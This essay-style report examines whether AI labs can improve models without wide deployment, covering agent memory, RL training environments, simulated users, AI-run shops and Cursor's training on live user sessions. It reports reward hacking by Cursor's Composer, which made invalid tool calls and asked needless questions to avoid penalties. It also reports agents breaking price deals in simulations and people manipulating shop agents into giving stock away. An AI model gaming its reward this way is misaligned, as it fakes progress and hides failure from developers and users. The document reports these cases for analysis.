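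The robot example is a better reply than it may seem, because a note containing a working program stores the skill itself. The next model can run the program without learning to play. A lot of digital work can be written as programs. A program probably can't capture an editor's sense of what an audience will enjoy, although examples may convey part of it. Notes could therefore make models much more capable at office work before anyone solves the problem Patel describes.

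In December 2025 Patel himself gave two reasons to doubt that the first lab with continual learning would pull far ahead. The first was diminishing returns from deployment. The first thousand copies of an AI consultant would each learn a great deal, the next thousand would learn less, and the millionth might see nothing important that the others had missed. If errors were proportional to the number of copies raised to the power −0.1, an arbitrary figure, ten times as many copies would remove only about a fifth of the errors. The second reason was that earlier advantages of this kind, such as having more chat users, had done little to reduce competition, and the top three labs kept overtaking one another every month or so.

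In his August essay, he predicts growing returns to the leader but doesn't revisit either point. The two positions fit together best if the advantage comes from knowledge of particular customers. A lab with a tenth as many users might know nearly as much about consulting in general, but it would know nothing about the online shop's payment system. The prediction that customers will find it hard to leave is therefore better supported than the prediction of an ever-growing lead in ability.

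Forecasters also disagree about timing. In June 2025 Patel gave even odds that by 2032 AI would learn any white-collar job as easily as a person does. Mowshowitz expects it sooner and quotes two others who broadly agree that such learning matters. Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the forecast *AI 2027*, gave even odds by the end of 2028, because he expects AI that can automate coding to speed up the search for better algorithms. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt thought labs would probably fully automate AI research before models could match the best humans at learning from few examples.

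Patel finds it implausible that an automated researcher without a child's ability to learn could solve a problem that people have failed to solve for most of a century. Forethought's reply to Reed depends on this being possible. Engineers often build machines that can do things the engineers can't, and an automated researcher could also make up for poor learning by running far more experiments.

### What labs have released

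Transformer reports that in August 2025 Anthropic's Amodei described evidence that continual learning was "not as difficult as it seems", and that Sholto Douglas, a researcher at the company, predicted a satisfying solution in 2026. As of early December 2026, no leading lab appears to have released a general-purpose model that keeps updating its weights from all kinds of customer work, and the closest thing Anthropic has announced relies on notes instead.

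Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) introduced a feature called "dreaming" in May, as a preview that developers must ask to join. Between jobs, a separate process reviews an agent's past sessions and notes for repeated mistakes and useful routines, then reorganises the notes, which a customer's agents can share. It doesn't involve practice in a simulated workplace. The legal AI company Harvey found that its agents' completion rates rose about sixfold in its tests, as the agents remembered things like how to work around awkward file types.

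Anthropic's *The components of agent memory* (November 2026) examines how well such notes work. Its definition of agent memory excludes changes to weights, according to 机器之心's *会做梦的AI，记性反而更好？* (2026), a Chinese article on the research. The gains were still substantial. On database questions from a continual-learning test, Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 0.838 with memory and 0.655 without, according to another Chinese report, IT之家's *Anthropic 研究称 Claude AI 智能体可以靠“做梦”变得更聪明*. In a test on about 350,000 company documents, Claude built a reference wiki by dreaming. The share of 25 questions it answered well enough rose from 13% to 48% as the number of dreaming sessions increased from 2 to 128. These tasks mostly reward remembering facts and rules, which suit written notes, so the results provide little evidence about skills like playing the saxophone.

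Other companies do change the weights, but separately for each customer. Inc. Russia describes Trajectory, an 18-person start-up whose customers take an open model, collect data on how well it does their work, and let the platform retrain it automatically. Harvey is also a Trajectory client. Snowflake's *Cortex Training* lets firms train their own models on records of their agents' work.

Cursor comes closer to pooled learning. Its Tab model, which suggests edits to programmers, learns from over 400 million requests a day, but Patel notes that it learns the same thing from all of them, namely which edits people accept. This is still far from combining lessons from workplaces as different as a shop, a law firm and a hospital.

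Research has not closed the gap either. Google's Nested Learning, a design in which some weights change quickly and others slowly, attracted much attention in late 2025. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told the publication Transformer that it probably just makes models "forget a little bit less". The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) describes a November experiment in which an open model edited its own weights and raised its accuracy on new mathematics problems from 57.2% to 63.8%. Each session started from the original weights, so the gains did not accumulate.

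Douglas's prediction therefore looks wrong unless notes count as a satisfying solution. Patel's forecast from December 2025 has held up better so far. He expected labs to release something in 2026 that they would call continual learning. He thought it would be real progress, but that human-level learning would take another five to ten years.

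## The case that labs can improve models without wide deployment

The slow arrival of continual learning matters less if a lab can make its models much better without customers. People who expect this point first to AI research, which researchers do on computers and which has numerical results. The people best able to judge that research already work at the lab and use the newest models every day. AI systems can also write practice tasks for other kinds of work, and a model trained on enough of them may be able to do jobs it has never seen. If it can't, automated researchers better than any human could look for a way for models to learn those jobs from less experience.

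The argument can hold even if one of its steps fails. If practice on built tasks carries over widely, nobody has to invent a better learning method. Otherwise, automated researchers could still work on inventing one. Someone who thinks labs need wide deployment therefore has to show that both routes would fail, or at least be slow.

### Research that a lab can score

Clark collects evidence that AI research suits this kind of practice. In CORE-Bench, an agent gets the code behind a scientific paper and must install everything, run it and answer questions about the output. The best score was about 21.5% on the hardest tasks in September 2024 and 95.5% in December 2025. Anthropic also has each new model speed up a small training program. Claude Opus 4 made it 2.9 times faster in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it 52 times faster in April 2026. A person would need four to eight hours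 to make it four times faster.

Labs can measure how fast a program runs without any users. PostTrainBench is a harder test, in which an agent tries to improve a small open model with further training. By April 2026 the best agents scored 25 to 28%, compared with 51% for versions trained by the models' own developers. Even this test mostly rewards skilled use of known methods. Clark thinks such work makes up most of AI research, because the field usually advances when people scale up something that works, see what breaks and fix it.

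Labs also have many users among their own staff. Clark writes that most of the people he meets at leading labs now code entirely through AI systems. These employees are probably better judges of AI research work than customers would be, since an engineer who asks for a faster training program can soon measure whether it is faster. Barber and Denain heard that labs build some RL environments themselves partly because their staff are experts in AI research and partly to keep their training priorities secret.

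### Can a lab train research judgement?

Nathan Lambert doubts that measurable tasks cover the important part of research. *State of play of AI progress*, a 2025 post on his newsletter Interconnects, argued against the forecast *AI 2027*. He wrote that researchers explore data, develop intuitions and sometimes commit to a large training run on a hunch. He saw AI systems heading instead towards rapid trial and error on narrow signals, such as test scores or loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. He thought this would make models a bit better but would never have led anyone to train GPT-3.

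While working on Tülu 3, for example, Lambert's team added a small set of synthetic instruction-following examples, and the model also got better at mathematics and reasoning. Lambert calls this a lucky find that nobody could have reached by steadily improving a score. He also discounts the rapid rise of test scores, because labs treat published tests as goals and pay thousands to millions of dollars for training data that looks practically identical to them.

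Ryan Greenblatt agreed in a reply in the comments that coding skill alone would not automate research, but he thought people could get from superhuman coders to superhuman researchers in roughly 3 to 10 years, even with a fixed supply of computing power. He suggested two ways to train the missing judgement.

One is to reward research insights that improve a model's performance, at least at small scale. For example, an agent might propose a new way to filter training text. The lab would train two small models, one with the filter and one without, and use the difference in performance as the reward. The other is to train models to predict the results of training runs. A large lab has records of many past runs, so it could score these predictions immediately, as the forecasting researchers described earlier did with predictions about past news. A model that can predict which experiments will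 work has at least some of the intuition Lambert describes.

Both proposals seem workable, but the first depends on small-scale results holding at large scale, and Greenblatt said only that they might. A filter could help a small model by removing difficult text that a larger one would have learned from. Clark describes a similar case, in which Anthropic set a team of agents to work on scalable oversight, the problem of supervising AI systems that may be more capable than their supervisors. The agents beat the company's own baseline in a small experiment, but their methods did not yet carry over to a production model. A lab could test more ideas at full size, but each test would be expensive, so the lab would get few results to learn from, as with elections and lawsuits.

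Published papers are a larger source of practice tasks. *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (Falck, Sabri and colleagues, 2026) introduces a set of tasks in which a model reproduces a paper's results and a program generates the marking scheme. Papers usually leave out details, so reproducing one takes some of the same trial and error as original research. But every task starts from a question that somebody already thought worth answering, so the model gets little practice at choosing questions.

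Finally, Greenblatt hoped that models would simply generalise, since he thinks many of their present abilities already come from fairly distant generalisation. Lambert replied that models' gains in some areas did not necessarily make them better at scientific reasoning or intuition. Greenblatt accepted that this might be a big part of their disagreement, because if labs were making no progress on large parts of the problem, faster research would still get stuck.

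### A proof that needed no customers

Lambert's post repeats Patel's question to Amodei about why models that had memorised so much human knowledge had not made a single discovery. That question is out of date in mathematics. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He found it with Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day, after several independent checks, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). An outside mathematician's computer checks also confirmed it, according to Michael Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized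 Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

Claude's proof of the Riemann Hypothesis could be judged without customers, because mathematicians had fixed the statement 167 years earlier and a program could check any attempt written in Lean. For a problem like this, a checkable target was enough to take a model past everything that people had managed. Claude did have help from an expert, Levent Alpöge, but he worked at the lab, so his help didn't depend on wide deployment. In Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Alpöge describes guiding the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

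The proof is much weaker evidence about work that nobody can check. For example, no program can certify that the online shop's subscription price is correct. Claude also did not have to find the problem, because mathematicians had decided long ago that this theorem was worth proving. The proof does not show that a model that becomes superhuman at mathematics also gets better at pricing. Months before the proof, Clark warned that mathematics and computer science might be exceptions that are unusually suited to AI. One founder of an environment company told Barber and Denain that mathematics tasks are easy to create but transfer less well to other abilities.

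### Environments written by AI

For work that has no proof checker, someone has to build a substitute. *Agent-World* (2026) describes two ways for AI to build one. A language model can act as the environment and make up the response to each action, or it can write a program backed by a database. The program behaves more consistently.

*Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the field, describes a system that divides the work among three agents. For the double-charging bug, one agent would get the shop's old code running, the next would write the test and the last would write the bug report. In another system, CLI-Gym, agents break working software to create bugs for other agents to fix. The shop's payment code could supply many practice bugs this way.

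The number of such environments is growing quickly. *EnvScaler* (2026) generated 191 environments with about 7,000 scenarios, and *Agent World Model* (Wang, Xu et al., 2026) produced 1,000 environments based on everyday situations. *SPADE* (2026) trains the designer of the environments together with the agent that practises in them, so the tasks get harder as the agent improves.

Good training environments are harder to produce than large numbers of them. A researcher at one lab told Barber and Denain that people often use AI to hastily build buggy copies of websites, and that many of the resulting environments are useless. In *Some thoughts on the environment problem in agent training*, an engineer who builds practice tasks warns that without realism an agent "only learns how to solve your labs". A typical built task has one broken part, while a real company may have a dozen connected services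 that each fail differently. Microsoft Research's *Echoverse* (2026) prioritizes the faithfulness of environments over their number for similar reasons.

More capable designers should make fewer careless mistakes, but they still can't include a fault they don't know about. If the shop's payment provider has an undocumented bug that retries cards at midnight, a simulated shop will lack that bug unless somebody has seen it happen.

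### How far practice carries over

Such omissions matter less if models learn general skills from practice. Several controlled studies have tested whether they do, and most found some transfer.

In *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data* (2026), researchers trained one copy of a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, on 25,000 real problems from programming contests and another on 20,000 synthetic problems spread over four kinds of environment. The second copy did better on two mathematics tests, although it was trained on programming, and was more likely to solve a programming problem at least once in ten attempts. But the real problems were contest puzzles, so the study doesn't compare synthetic tasks with tasks from people's actual work.

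Varying the practice environments seems to have helped. *ReSyn* (2026) spread the same number of practice problems over more environments and got substantially better results. Training on the whole collection raised scores on two sets of reasoning puzzles by a relative 14% and 27% (a rise from 10% to 12.7% would count as 27%). The model in *Agent World Model* practised only in synthetic environments, and it also did well on three tests of tool use that those environments were not built to match.

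Realism may matter less than other features of a training environment. *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (2026) compared environments by how well agents trained in them performed elsewhere. Agents that practised Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes around a grid, did better in a simulated science laboratory than agents that practised household chores in the more realistic ALFWorld. The paper recommends environments that require more planning and give the agent more information about its surroundings. If the result holds for harder work, a lab could teach some useful skills without closely copying real workplaces.

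Other results are less encouraging. *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (2026) trained agents in a single environment and tested them in others. Most agents improved in the unfamiliar environments, but by much less than in the one they had trained in, and some got worse. How much they gained depended heavily on the new environment.

*Breaking Barriers* (2025) reports results for law, finance and medicine, which are further from the usual training tasks. The researchers trained a model on mathematics, and the table gives its scores after half a pass through the training problems and after two full passes.

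| Test | After half a pass | After two passes |
|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 80.4% | 83.8% |
| Law (LegalBench) | 58.5% | 58.5% |
| Finance (FinBen) | 50.0% | 46.9% |
| Medical research (PubMedQA) | 66.0% | 64.6% |

The extra practice helped with school mathematics but not with law, and the other two scores fell slightly. The comparison leaves out any benefit from the first half-pass. The model also practised only one subject, so the result doesn't refute the claim that variety produces transfer.

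*Corecraft* (Mehta, 2026) had more success with training closer to office work. It trained the open model GLM 4.6 in a detailed simulation of customer support, with tasks designed by experts. After one training pass, the model's success rate on held-out tasks rose from 25.37% to 36.76%, though it still failed almost two-thirds of them. The paper also reports gains on kinds of tasks not used in training.

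All these studies measure success on other artificial tasks or written tests. They support the claim that practice in one simulation can help in another, but they don't test whether it helps in a working hospital or shop.

The studies may also be too small to settle the matter. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *The upcoming GPT-3 moment for RL*, accept that skills from current RL generalise poorly, but expect this to change with scale. They think RL is still where language models were before GPT-3, when developers adapted models to one narrow task at a time. GPT-3 could do many tasks after seeing only a few examples, because it had trained on far more text. The three founded Mechanize, the environment company that Reed cites.

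They estimate that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, trained on about 600,000 mathematics problems. At five minutes each, the problems would take a person about six years of continuous work. Using as much computing power on reinforcement learning as labs then used on pretraining would require roughly 10,000 years' worth of tasks across thousands of environments.

RL has no freely available supply of scored tasks comparable to the web text GPT-3 learned from. Barnett and colleagues propose creating such tasks by having models rebuild existing software from a detailed specification, then checking whether the copy behaves like the original. They doubt that even this would automate all labour, because a model that learned to build complex programs might still be poor at management and at planning outside software. That concession deserves some weight because their company sells RL environments.

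### Simulated users

Many jobs also involve another person, and a lab that wants to simulate those jobs has to simulate the person too. Developers usually have an ordinary assistant model play the user. *Flipping the Dialogue* (Naous, Laban and colleagues, 2025) found that assistants play users poorly because their training has made them clear, cooperative and helpful. In that role, they rarely end a conversation. A better assistant can also be a worse simulated user. In one test, the simulated user asked a multiple-choice question, and the assistant replied that it didn't know and asked for the answer. GPT-4o stayed in character as the user only 39% of the time, while the smaller GPT-4o-mini did so 80% of the time.

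The researchers built a purpose-made simulator from real ChatGPT conversations. GPT-4o summarised what each user wanted, leaving out the details. The researchers then trained a small model on about 344,000 of the conversations to predict the user's messages instead of the assistant's, given the summary and the conversation so far. The model also learned to predict when the user would leave. For the double-charging bug, the summary might be "get a payment fault fixed". The simulated engineer might first write that some customers were paying twice, and mention retried cards only after the first repair failed.

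This simulator stayed in character 94% of the time, and its wording was much closer to real users' wording. The researchers then had GPT-4o help simulated users with 65 math and programming tasks. GPT-4o scored 74.6% when another copy of GPT-4o played the user and 57.4% with the trained simulator, which repeated itself, left out optional details and made extra demands.

The lower score doesn't prove that the second simulation was more accurate, because a confusing but unrealistic simulated user would also lower it. The researchers did not have real people attempt the same tasks with GPT-4o, and they had to add rules to suppress noise from their small model. They also say that developers still need to work with real experts in fields such as law, science and creative writing.

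These results help the case against wide deployment less than they first appear to, because the simulator learned from people using a deployed product. Another company had deployed that product and the conversations were public, so a lab could train the simulator without any users of its own, but the simulator would represent how people behaved with that earlier model. It also imitates what users write without having anything at stake. A real customer who is charged twice can find the second charge on a bank statement, but a simulated customer can complain only about faults that the designers have put into the environment or that it has made up.

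### A simulated business and two real ones

Andon Labs, which tests AI agents, runs both simulated and real businesses. In its simulation *Vending-Bench 2*, an agent starts with $500 and manages a vending machine for a simulated year, finding suppliers, negotiating by email, setting prices and paying a $2 daily fee. The score is the final bank balance, averaged over five runs. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra led with $15,515, followed by Claude Opus 5 with $11,182. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* cites Andon's estimate that a good human strategy could make about $63,000, so the best model earned roughly a quarter of that.

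The company also helped Anthropic set up a real shop in its San Francisco office. In the first phase, Claude Sonnet 3.7 lost money, and staff talked it into selling tungsten cubes at a loss. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase with Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5, in which loss-making weeks largely disappeared and the business expanded to New York and London. Anthropic had not trained either model to keep a shop. It attributes the improvement to newer models, better tools and a rule that the agent check prices and delivery times before making an offer.

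This is some of the best evidence for the labs' case, since general improvements and a few procedures made a failing real business mostly profitable. But the agents still needed a lot of human help. They were ready to sign a contract fixing the future price of onions, which a 1958 US law forbids. The shopkeeper agent also offered an employee a security job at $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage. Anthropic concludes that simulations "only get you so far". The designer of a simulation would be very unlikely to think of including the onion law.

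*Project Vend* also shows a limit of internal use. Anthropic's staff were useful customers because they kept trying to trick the agent, but after many months they lost interest. Anthropic then handed a machine over to reporters at the Wall Street Journal. According to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026), the reporters manipulated it into giving away its entire stock. The lab needed outsiders to find new weaknesses, but a single newsroom was enough to do so.

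Andon's next experiment has gone worse. In April 2026 it opened Andon Market, a real shop in San Francisco run by Luna, an agent that uses Claude. etailment's *KI-Agentin Luna* (2026) reported that after five months, a little over $60,000 of the $100,000 budget was left. Revenue was about $20,000, roughly as much as the AI had cost to run. Luna was charging $48 for a book that normally costs $25. Free Press Journal's *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store* reported that Luna had also written an attendance policy and then lost track of it. One employee was late for 17 of 23 shifts before Andon's staff told Luna to look up the policy. Luna then recommended dismissing the employee.

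The simulated profits and the real losses are hard to compare directly. Andon pays $7,500 a month for the shop, according to Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026), and its founders opened it to test the agent, with little concern for profit. A gift shop with employees is also harder to run than a vending machine.

Forgetting a policy over several months is the kind of incoherence that Vending-Bench 2 tests for, so practice in a simulation might reduce it. The same practice may not stop an agent from stocking things that few people want. Simulated sales depend on factors such as price, weather and season, and an agent can learn to respond to those without learning what passers-by in one part of San Francisco want from a gift shop.

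Developers can at least use lessons from real businesses to improve a simulation. After running real vending machines, Andon added dishonest suppliers, late deliveries and customers demanding refunds to the second version of its benchmark. The founders told Observer that they also hope to use what they learn from the shop to improve their tests. A few real sites could therefore improve a simulation in which models practise thousands of times.

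The company has staged price wars by putting several agents in the same simulated market. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price to its competitors and soon sold below it. A lab can therefore study how agents react to one another without deploying them, although the customers are still simulated.

Simulated profit is also a risky training target. Andon's co-founder Lukas Petersson said that more ruthless models had made more money in tests, while Luna's employees liked its generosity with days off. A lab that trained a model only to maximise a simulated bank balance might get a more profitable manager that people did not want to work for.

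### What the spending suggests

Labs spend heavily on built tasks even though they already have many users. Barber and Denain cite a September 2025 report that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on RL environments in the following year. This is some evidence that built tasks can improve models, since a lab would be unlikely to pay so much for something it already got from ordinary use.

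Such purchases still aren't evidence of how far skills transfer, since a lab would pay to fix a known weakness whether or not the skills transferred. Labs also spend far less on them than on computing. Mechanize estimates that labs spend about $2,400 on computing for each task during RL, more than most tasks cost to buy. OpenAI alone was projected to spend around $19 billion on computing for research and development in 2026.

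The labs' purchases are more informative. Barber and Denain found rapid growth in demand for office tasks, such as filing expense reports and updating customer records. This suggests that practice at mathematics and coding had not made models good enough at these tasks. Kantrowitz quotes a product manager at Scale AI, which also sells environments, as saying that RL produces some generalisation but has "fundamental limitations".

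The people who build environments also rely on knowledge from real use. One researcher told Barber and Denain that designers need to know how people use the tools. Labs have partnered with product companies, as OpenAI has with Shopify and Stripe, and Barber and Denain think it likely that these companies often help create tasks. This way, a lab could train on an online shop's past faults even if the shop had never used the lab's model. Built tasks can thus replace wide deployment, but they may not stay realistic without regular information from workplaces.

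Mechanize supports only half of the case that labs can improve models without wide deployment. It describes its environments as practical simulations of real work and believes they can help to automate most jobs. But it bets that most of AI's value will come from automating ordinary labour rather than from "geniuses in a data center". Mechanize sells simulations of ordinary labour, so both beliefs serve its commercial interests.

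### Leaving the rest to better researchers

Greenblatt argues that superhuman researchers could close the remaining gap by working out how to handle real-world tasks, even if people would have needed a long time to do so. He points out that the field took only about a decade to get from AlexNet, an image-recognition program from 2012, to GPT-4. He acknowledges that this progress also depended on enormous growth in computing power.

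Lambert expects the work to resemble robotics, where progress has been slow. Each system allows different actions, so a model that controls one can't simply be connected to the next. Real systems also change over time, and much of the additional training would only keep performance from declining. Robotics is a fair comparison for factories and laboratories, but a weaker one for office work, where a model can act through text and ordinary software almost everywhere.

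Neither of them can point to an automated researcher that has tried. If one did find a more efficient way to learn, the lab would still have to test it on work outside the lab, as Forethought's proposal also assumes. A few places might be enough. Andon learned about dishonest suppliers from a handful of vending machines, and it can see every price, message and sale in its shop. A lab with millions of chat users usually can't see those details of its users' businesses. For testing a new learning method, a few dozen businesses that a lab ran or paid to observe could be more useful than a mass-market product.

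## What user behaviour can teach a model

A lab learns little about its users' businesses from a mass-market product, but it can see how huge numbers of people react to a model's output. The best-documented attempt to train on those reactions comes from the code editor Cursor. SpaceX bought Cursor in August 2026 and, according to Engadget's *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (2026), renamed it Grok Build in November. The editor's coding agent, Composer, does work like fixing the online shop's double charging.

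### A new version every five hours

Cursor first trains Composer in simulated coding environments, which have no real customer. In Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Federico Cassano of Cursor says that a model can also sometimes work out that its environment is fake. The company therefore adds a stage of training on live sessions, which Jackson and colleagues described in March 2026 as "real-time RL".

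Each cycle takes about five hours and starts with the version of Composer that users currently have. Cursor's software records how they respond to Composer's work and converts billions of tokens from these sessions into rewards. Training makes the steps that led to the agent's repair more likely if the shop's engineer keeps it, and less likely if the engineer writes back that customers are still paying twice. Cursor then updates the weights and runs the new version through a set of tests, including its own CursorBench, to check that nothing has become much worse. If the results are good, Cursor releases the new version and uses people's responses to it in the next cycle.

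In an A/B test on live traffic, this training improved Composer 1.5 on three measures. The agent's edits stayed in the user's code 2.28% more often, users sent dissatisfied follow-ups 3.13% less often, and latency, the time they waited for the model, fell by 10.3%. The first two changes are small. If 100 of every 1,000 requests had led to a dissatisfied follow-up, a 3.13% cut would leave about 97. The biggest improvement was in latency, which a company can measure without asking what users think. Jackson and colleagues don't give starting rates or margins of error, or say how many updates it took to get these gains.

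Cursor releases new versions often to get on-policy data, meaning data produced by the same version of the model that it is training. The model acts differently after an update, so older sessions partly record the mistakes of a version no longer in use. Training on old data also makes it easier to push a change too far. If users preferred shorter explanations and Cursor kept training on the same week of sessions, the explanations would keep shrinking, with no new reactions to show that they had become too short.

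Even with fresh data, Jackson and colleagues found the signal noisy and needed large batches to make progress. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment*, which describes an attempt at similar training for code completion, partly explains why. Each live request gets only one answer and one reaction, so GRPO has no other answers to compare it with. RLinf's version uses the reward for that single answer and limits how far any update can move the model. But an engineer might discard a good repair because a colleague has already fixed the bug, and without a second attempt to compare, such accidents average out only over a great many sessions. RLinf had too few real users for that, so it used another language model to score the completions.

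### When doing nothing scores best

Live training also gave Composer new opportunities for reward hacking. The agent works by calling tools, for example to open a file or run a command. Cursor originally discarded any training example that contained an invalid tool call. Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail, which kept it from being penalized for those failures. Cursor fixed this by including invalid calls as negative examples.

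The other case was harder to spot because it involved clarifying questions, which a good engineer also asks when a request is ambiguous. Part of Composer's reward depended on the edits it made, and it received no penalty for code it hadn't written, so it learned to put off risky edits by asking the user questions. Nothing in the reward discouraged it from doing this indefinitely, and its rate of editing began to fall steeply. Cursor noticed the drop through monitoring and changed the reward to stabilise the rate.

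An earlier Cursor product shows why an option with no penalty is so attractive. A programmer accepts the Tab model's suggested edits by pressing the Tab key. Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, gives a simplified version of its reward, which is 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If *p* is the chance that the user accepts, the expected reward for making a suggestion is

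0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25.

The model therefore does best to make a suggestion when the chance of acceptance is above 25% and stay silent otherwise. Cursor wanted this from Tab because a bad suggestion interrupts a programmer who could have carried on typing. The same scoring is a problem for Composer, because the shop still needs its repair even when Composer is unlikely to get one accepted. If the chance of acceptance were 20%, trying would score −0.05 on average on Tab's scale, while asking a question would score 0.

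After this training, Tab made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. For the same amount of typing, users would therefore have accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01). The new model mostly learned when not to make a suggestion. This helps programmers, but it doesn't show that Tab became better at predicting what they wanted to write. Jain says that GitHub's rival product, Copilot, had addressed the same problem with a separate filter, a simple statistical model with 11 inputs that hid any suggestion scoring below 15%.

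Jackson and colleagues argue that live use raises the risk of reward hacking but also makes it harder to get away with, because real users want their work done and each attempted hack works like a bug report. The two cases only partly support this. In both, the fault lay in how Cursor turned behaviour into rewards, and Composer could exploit it without fooling any users. A user who is asked one unnecessary question may simply answer it. At least in the second case, the company found the problem because someone there was watching a graph of editing rates.

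Longer tasks will change this kind of training. Composer usually gets a reaction within an hour of suggesting an edit, but Jackson and colleagues expect future agents to work alone for several hours at a time. Users will then react less often, but each reaction should be more informative because they will be judging a finished piece of work. The developer will also have to divide the credit for each reaction among more steps.

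### Learning from the next message

A reward measures only how good an answer was, while a user's reply such as "It still happens when a card is retried" also shows what was wrong with it. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* describes how to use that information without first reducing it to a score. The method is a form of self-distillation, in which the model's predictions with extra information become the target for its predictions without it.

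Let *x* be the conversation so far, *y* the model's answer and *o* the user's next message. The researchers put *o* into the model's context, labelled as a future message that should guide the answer, and recalculate how probable each token of the original answer would have been. The model doesn't write anything new. For the *i*-th token, *y*ᵢ, the training signal is

*A*ᵢ = log *P*(*y*ᵢ | *x*, *o*, *y*₁…*y*ᵢ₋₁) − log *P*(*y*ᵢ | *x*, *y*₁…*y*ᵢ₋₁).

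Training makes a token more likely if *A*ᵢ is positive and less likely if it is negative. On average, this has the same effect as moving the model's whole set of predictions towards those it would have made after reading the reply.

Suppose a user asks for an email to a colleague, and the model starts its draft with "Hey", which it gave a probability of 0.30. The user replies, "Rewrite in a formal, professional tone." With that message in its context, the model gives "Hey" a probability of only 0.03, so *A* is log(0.03/0.30), or about −2.3, and training pushes strongly against the word. The word "Friday" might go from 0.50 to 0.55, a signal of only +0.1. If the user had changed the subject and asked for 27 × 4, the probabilities would barely have changed. The researchers saw this pattern in a set of examples, which suggests that replies unrelated to the answer have little effect on training.

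They tested it on WildChat, a public collection of over a million conversations between people and ChatGPT. They trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on 14,000 conversations containing about 50,000 replies. These came from a subset of WildChat, roughly 3% of the conversations, that cont
ains signs of feedback such as complaints and requests for revision. The model's win rate on AlpacaEval, in which a model compares answers to general requests, rose from 49.3% to 51.9%. Its score on IFEval, which checks whether answers obey explicit instructions, rose from 83.9% to 85.0%, and its score on a set of hard mathematics and coding requests rose from 14.0% to 15.5%. With 14,000 conversations picked at random, the gains on AlpacaEval and IFEval were about half as large, and the mathematics and coding score fell to 13.4%.

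The data were off-policy, because older OpenAI models had written the answers in WildChat. The gains came from what users said about those answers, not from copying them. Learning from the users' replies raised the AlpacaEval win rate of a smaller model, Qwen3-4B, from 37.9% to 46.1%, whereas training it to imitate the answers halved the rate to 18.9%. Learning from the replies did make Qwen3-4B slightly worse at mathematics and coding, perhaps because a weaker model is less able to work out what a complaint implies.

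Because the method depends on the model's own understanding, it mostly teaches a model to do unprompted what it could already do after feedback. If the shop's engineer mentions retried cards, the model has to know how a retry could cause a second charge before it can tell which lines of its repair were wrong. If it couldn't have fixed the bug even after reading the complaint, its second set of predictions is no better than the first, and there is nothing useful to distil. A reply can still supply a fact, such as a quirk of the shop's payment provider.

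That is enough for it to learn people's preferences. In a further experiment, Claude Haiku 4.5 played a user whose preferences came in three stages, each lasting 500 interactions. Qwen3-8B learned each new preference without losing the earlier ones. This is mildly encouraging for continual learning, but the user was simulated and the three preferences were compatible. Conflicting preferences, such as two shops' opposite refund policies, would be a harder test.

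Cursor already uses the same idea in a commercial model, but without feedback from users. *Introducing Composer 2.5* gives the example of an agent that calls a nonexistent tool, gets an error and carries on. One mistake among hundreds of tool calls hardly affects the final reward. Cursor therefore inserts a written hint listing the available tools at the point of the mistake, then trains the model towards the predictions it makes with the hint. The company used this method for coding style and communication. A developer who already knows what went wrong can write the feedback instead of waiting for a customer to complain.

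### Turning complaints into a reusable judge

In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to classify users' messages in WildChat. They found that 26.5% were renewed attempts at a request with feedback added, while only 1.25% expressed praise or satisfaction. After the fifth turn, 83% of messages were renewed attempts with feedback, so people who are still talking to a chatbot at that point are mostly trying to get it to correct something.

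The researchers, most of them at Meta, trained Llama-3.1-8B on these conversations in two ways. In the first, the model rewrites an unsatisfactory answer using the user's complaint, and training then makes the rewrite more likely relative to the original. If the shop's engineer asked for figures on how many customers had paid twice, the version with figures would become the preferred answer. The second method also works for requests that drew no complaint. A model summarises the user's past conversations as a "persona", such as someone who likes short answers with evidence. The model being trained writes 64 answers to a request, and a reward model given the persona picks the best and the worst for training.

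*WILDREWARD* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) uses the same conversations to train the reward model itself. Of the 10,000 follow-up messages the researchers classified, about 82% gave no explicit feedback, 17% were negative and 1% positive. For the full dataset, they sorted replies into five levels of satisfaction and dropped the ambiguous middle level, which left 186,000 answers labelled from 1 (explicit rejection) to 4 (explicit satisfaction). The reward model learns to estimate the chances that an answer belongs above levels 1, 2 and 3, and its score is 1 plus the sum of those chances. An answer with chances of 90%, 60% and 10% would score 2.6.

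A reward model of this kind gets around the limit of one reaction per request because it can score eight different repairs to the shop's code, as often as the developer likes. In tests of reward models' accuracy, the larger WILDREWARD model beat all the conventional ones at ignoring superficial features such as length and style, scoring 69.7% to the best conventional model's 62.8%. On the widely used RewardBench, it scored 86.0%, well below the top model's 95.1%.

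Both papers compare their results with similar training that leaves out the users' judgements. These comparisons matter more than the headline gains, because almost any extra RL tends to raise a small model's scores. The table's first three rows come from Jin and colleagues, and the last comes from Peng and colleagues.

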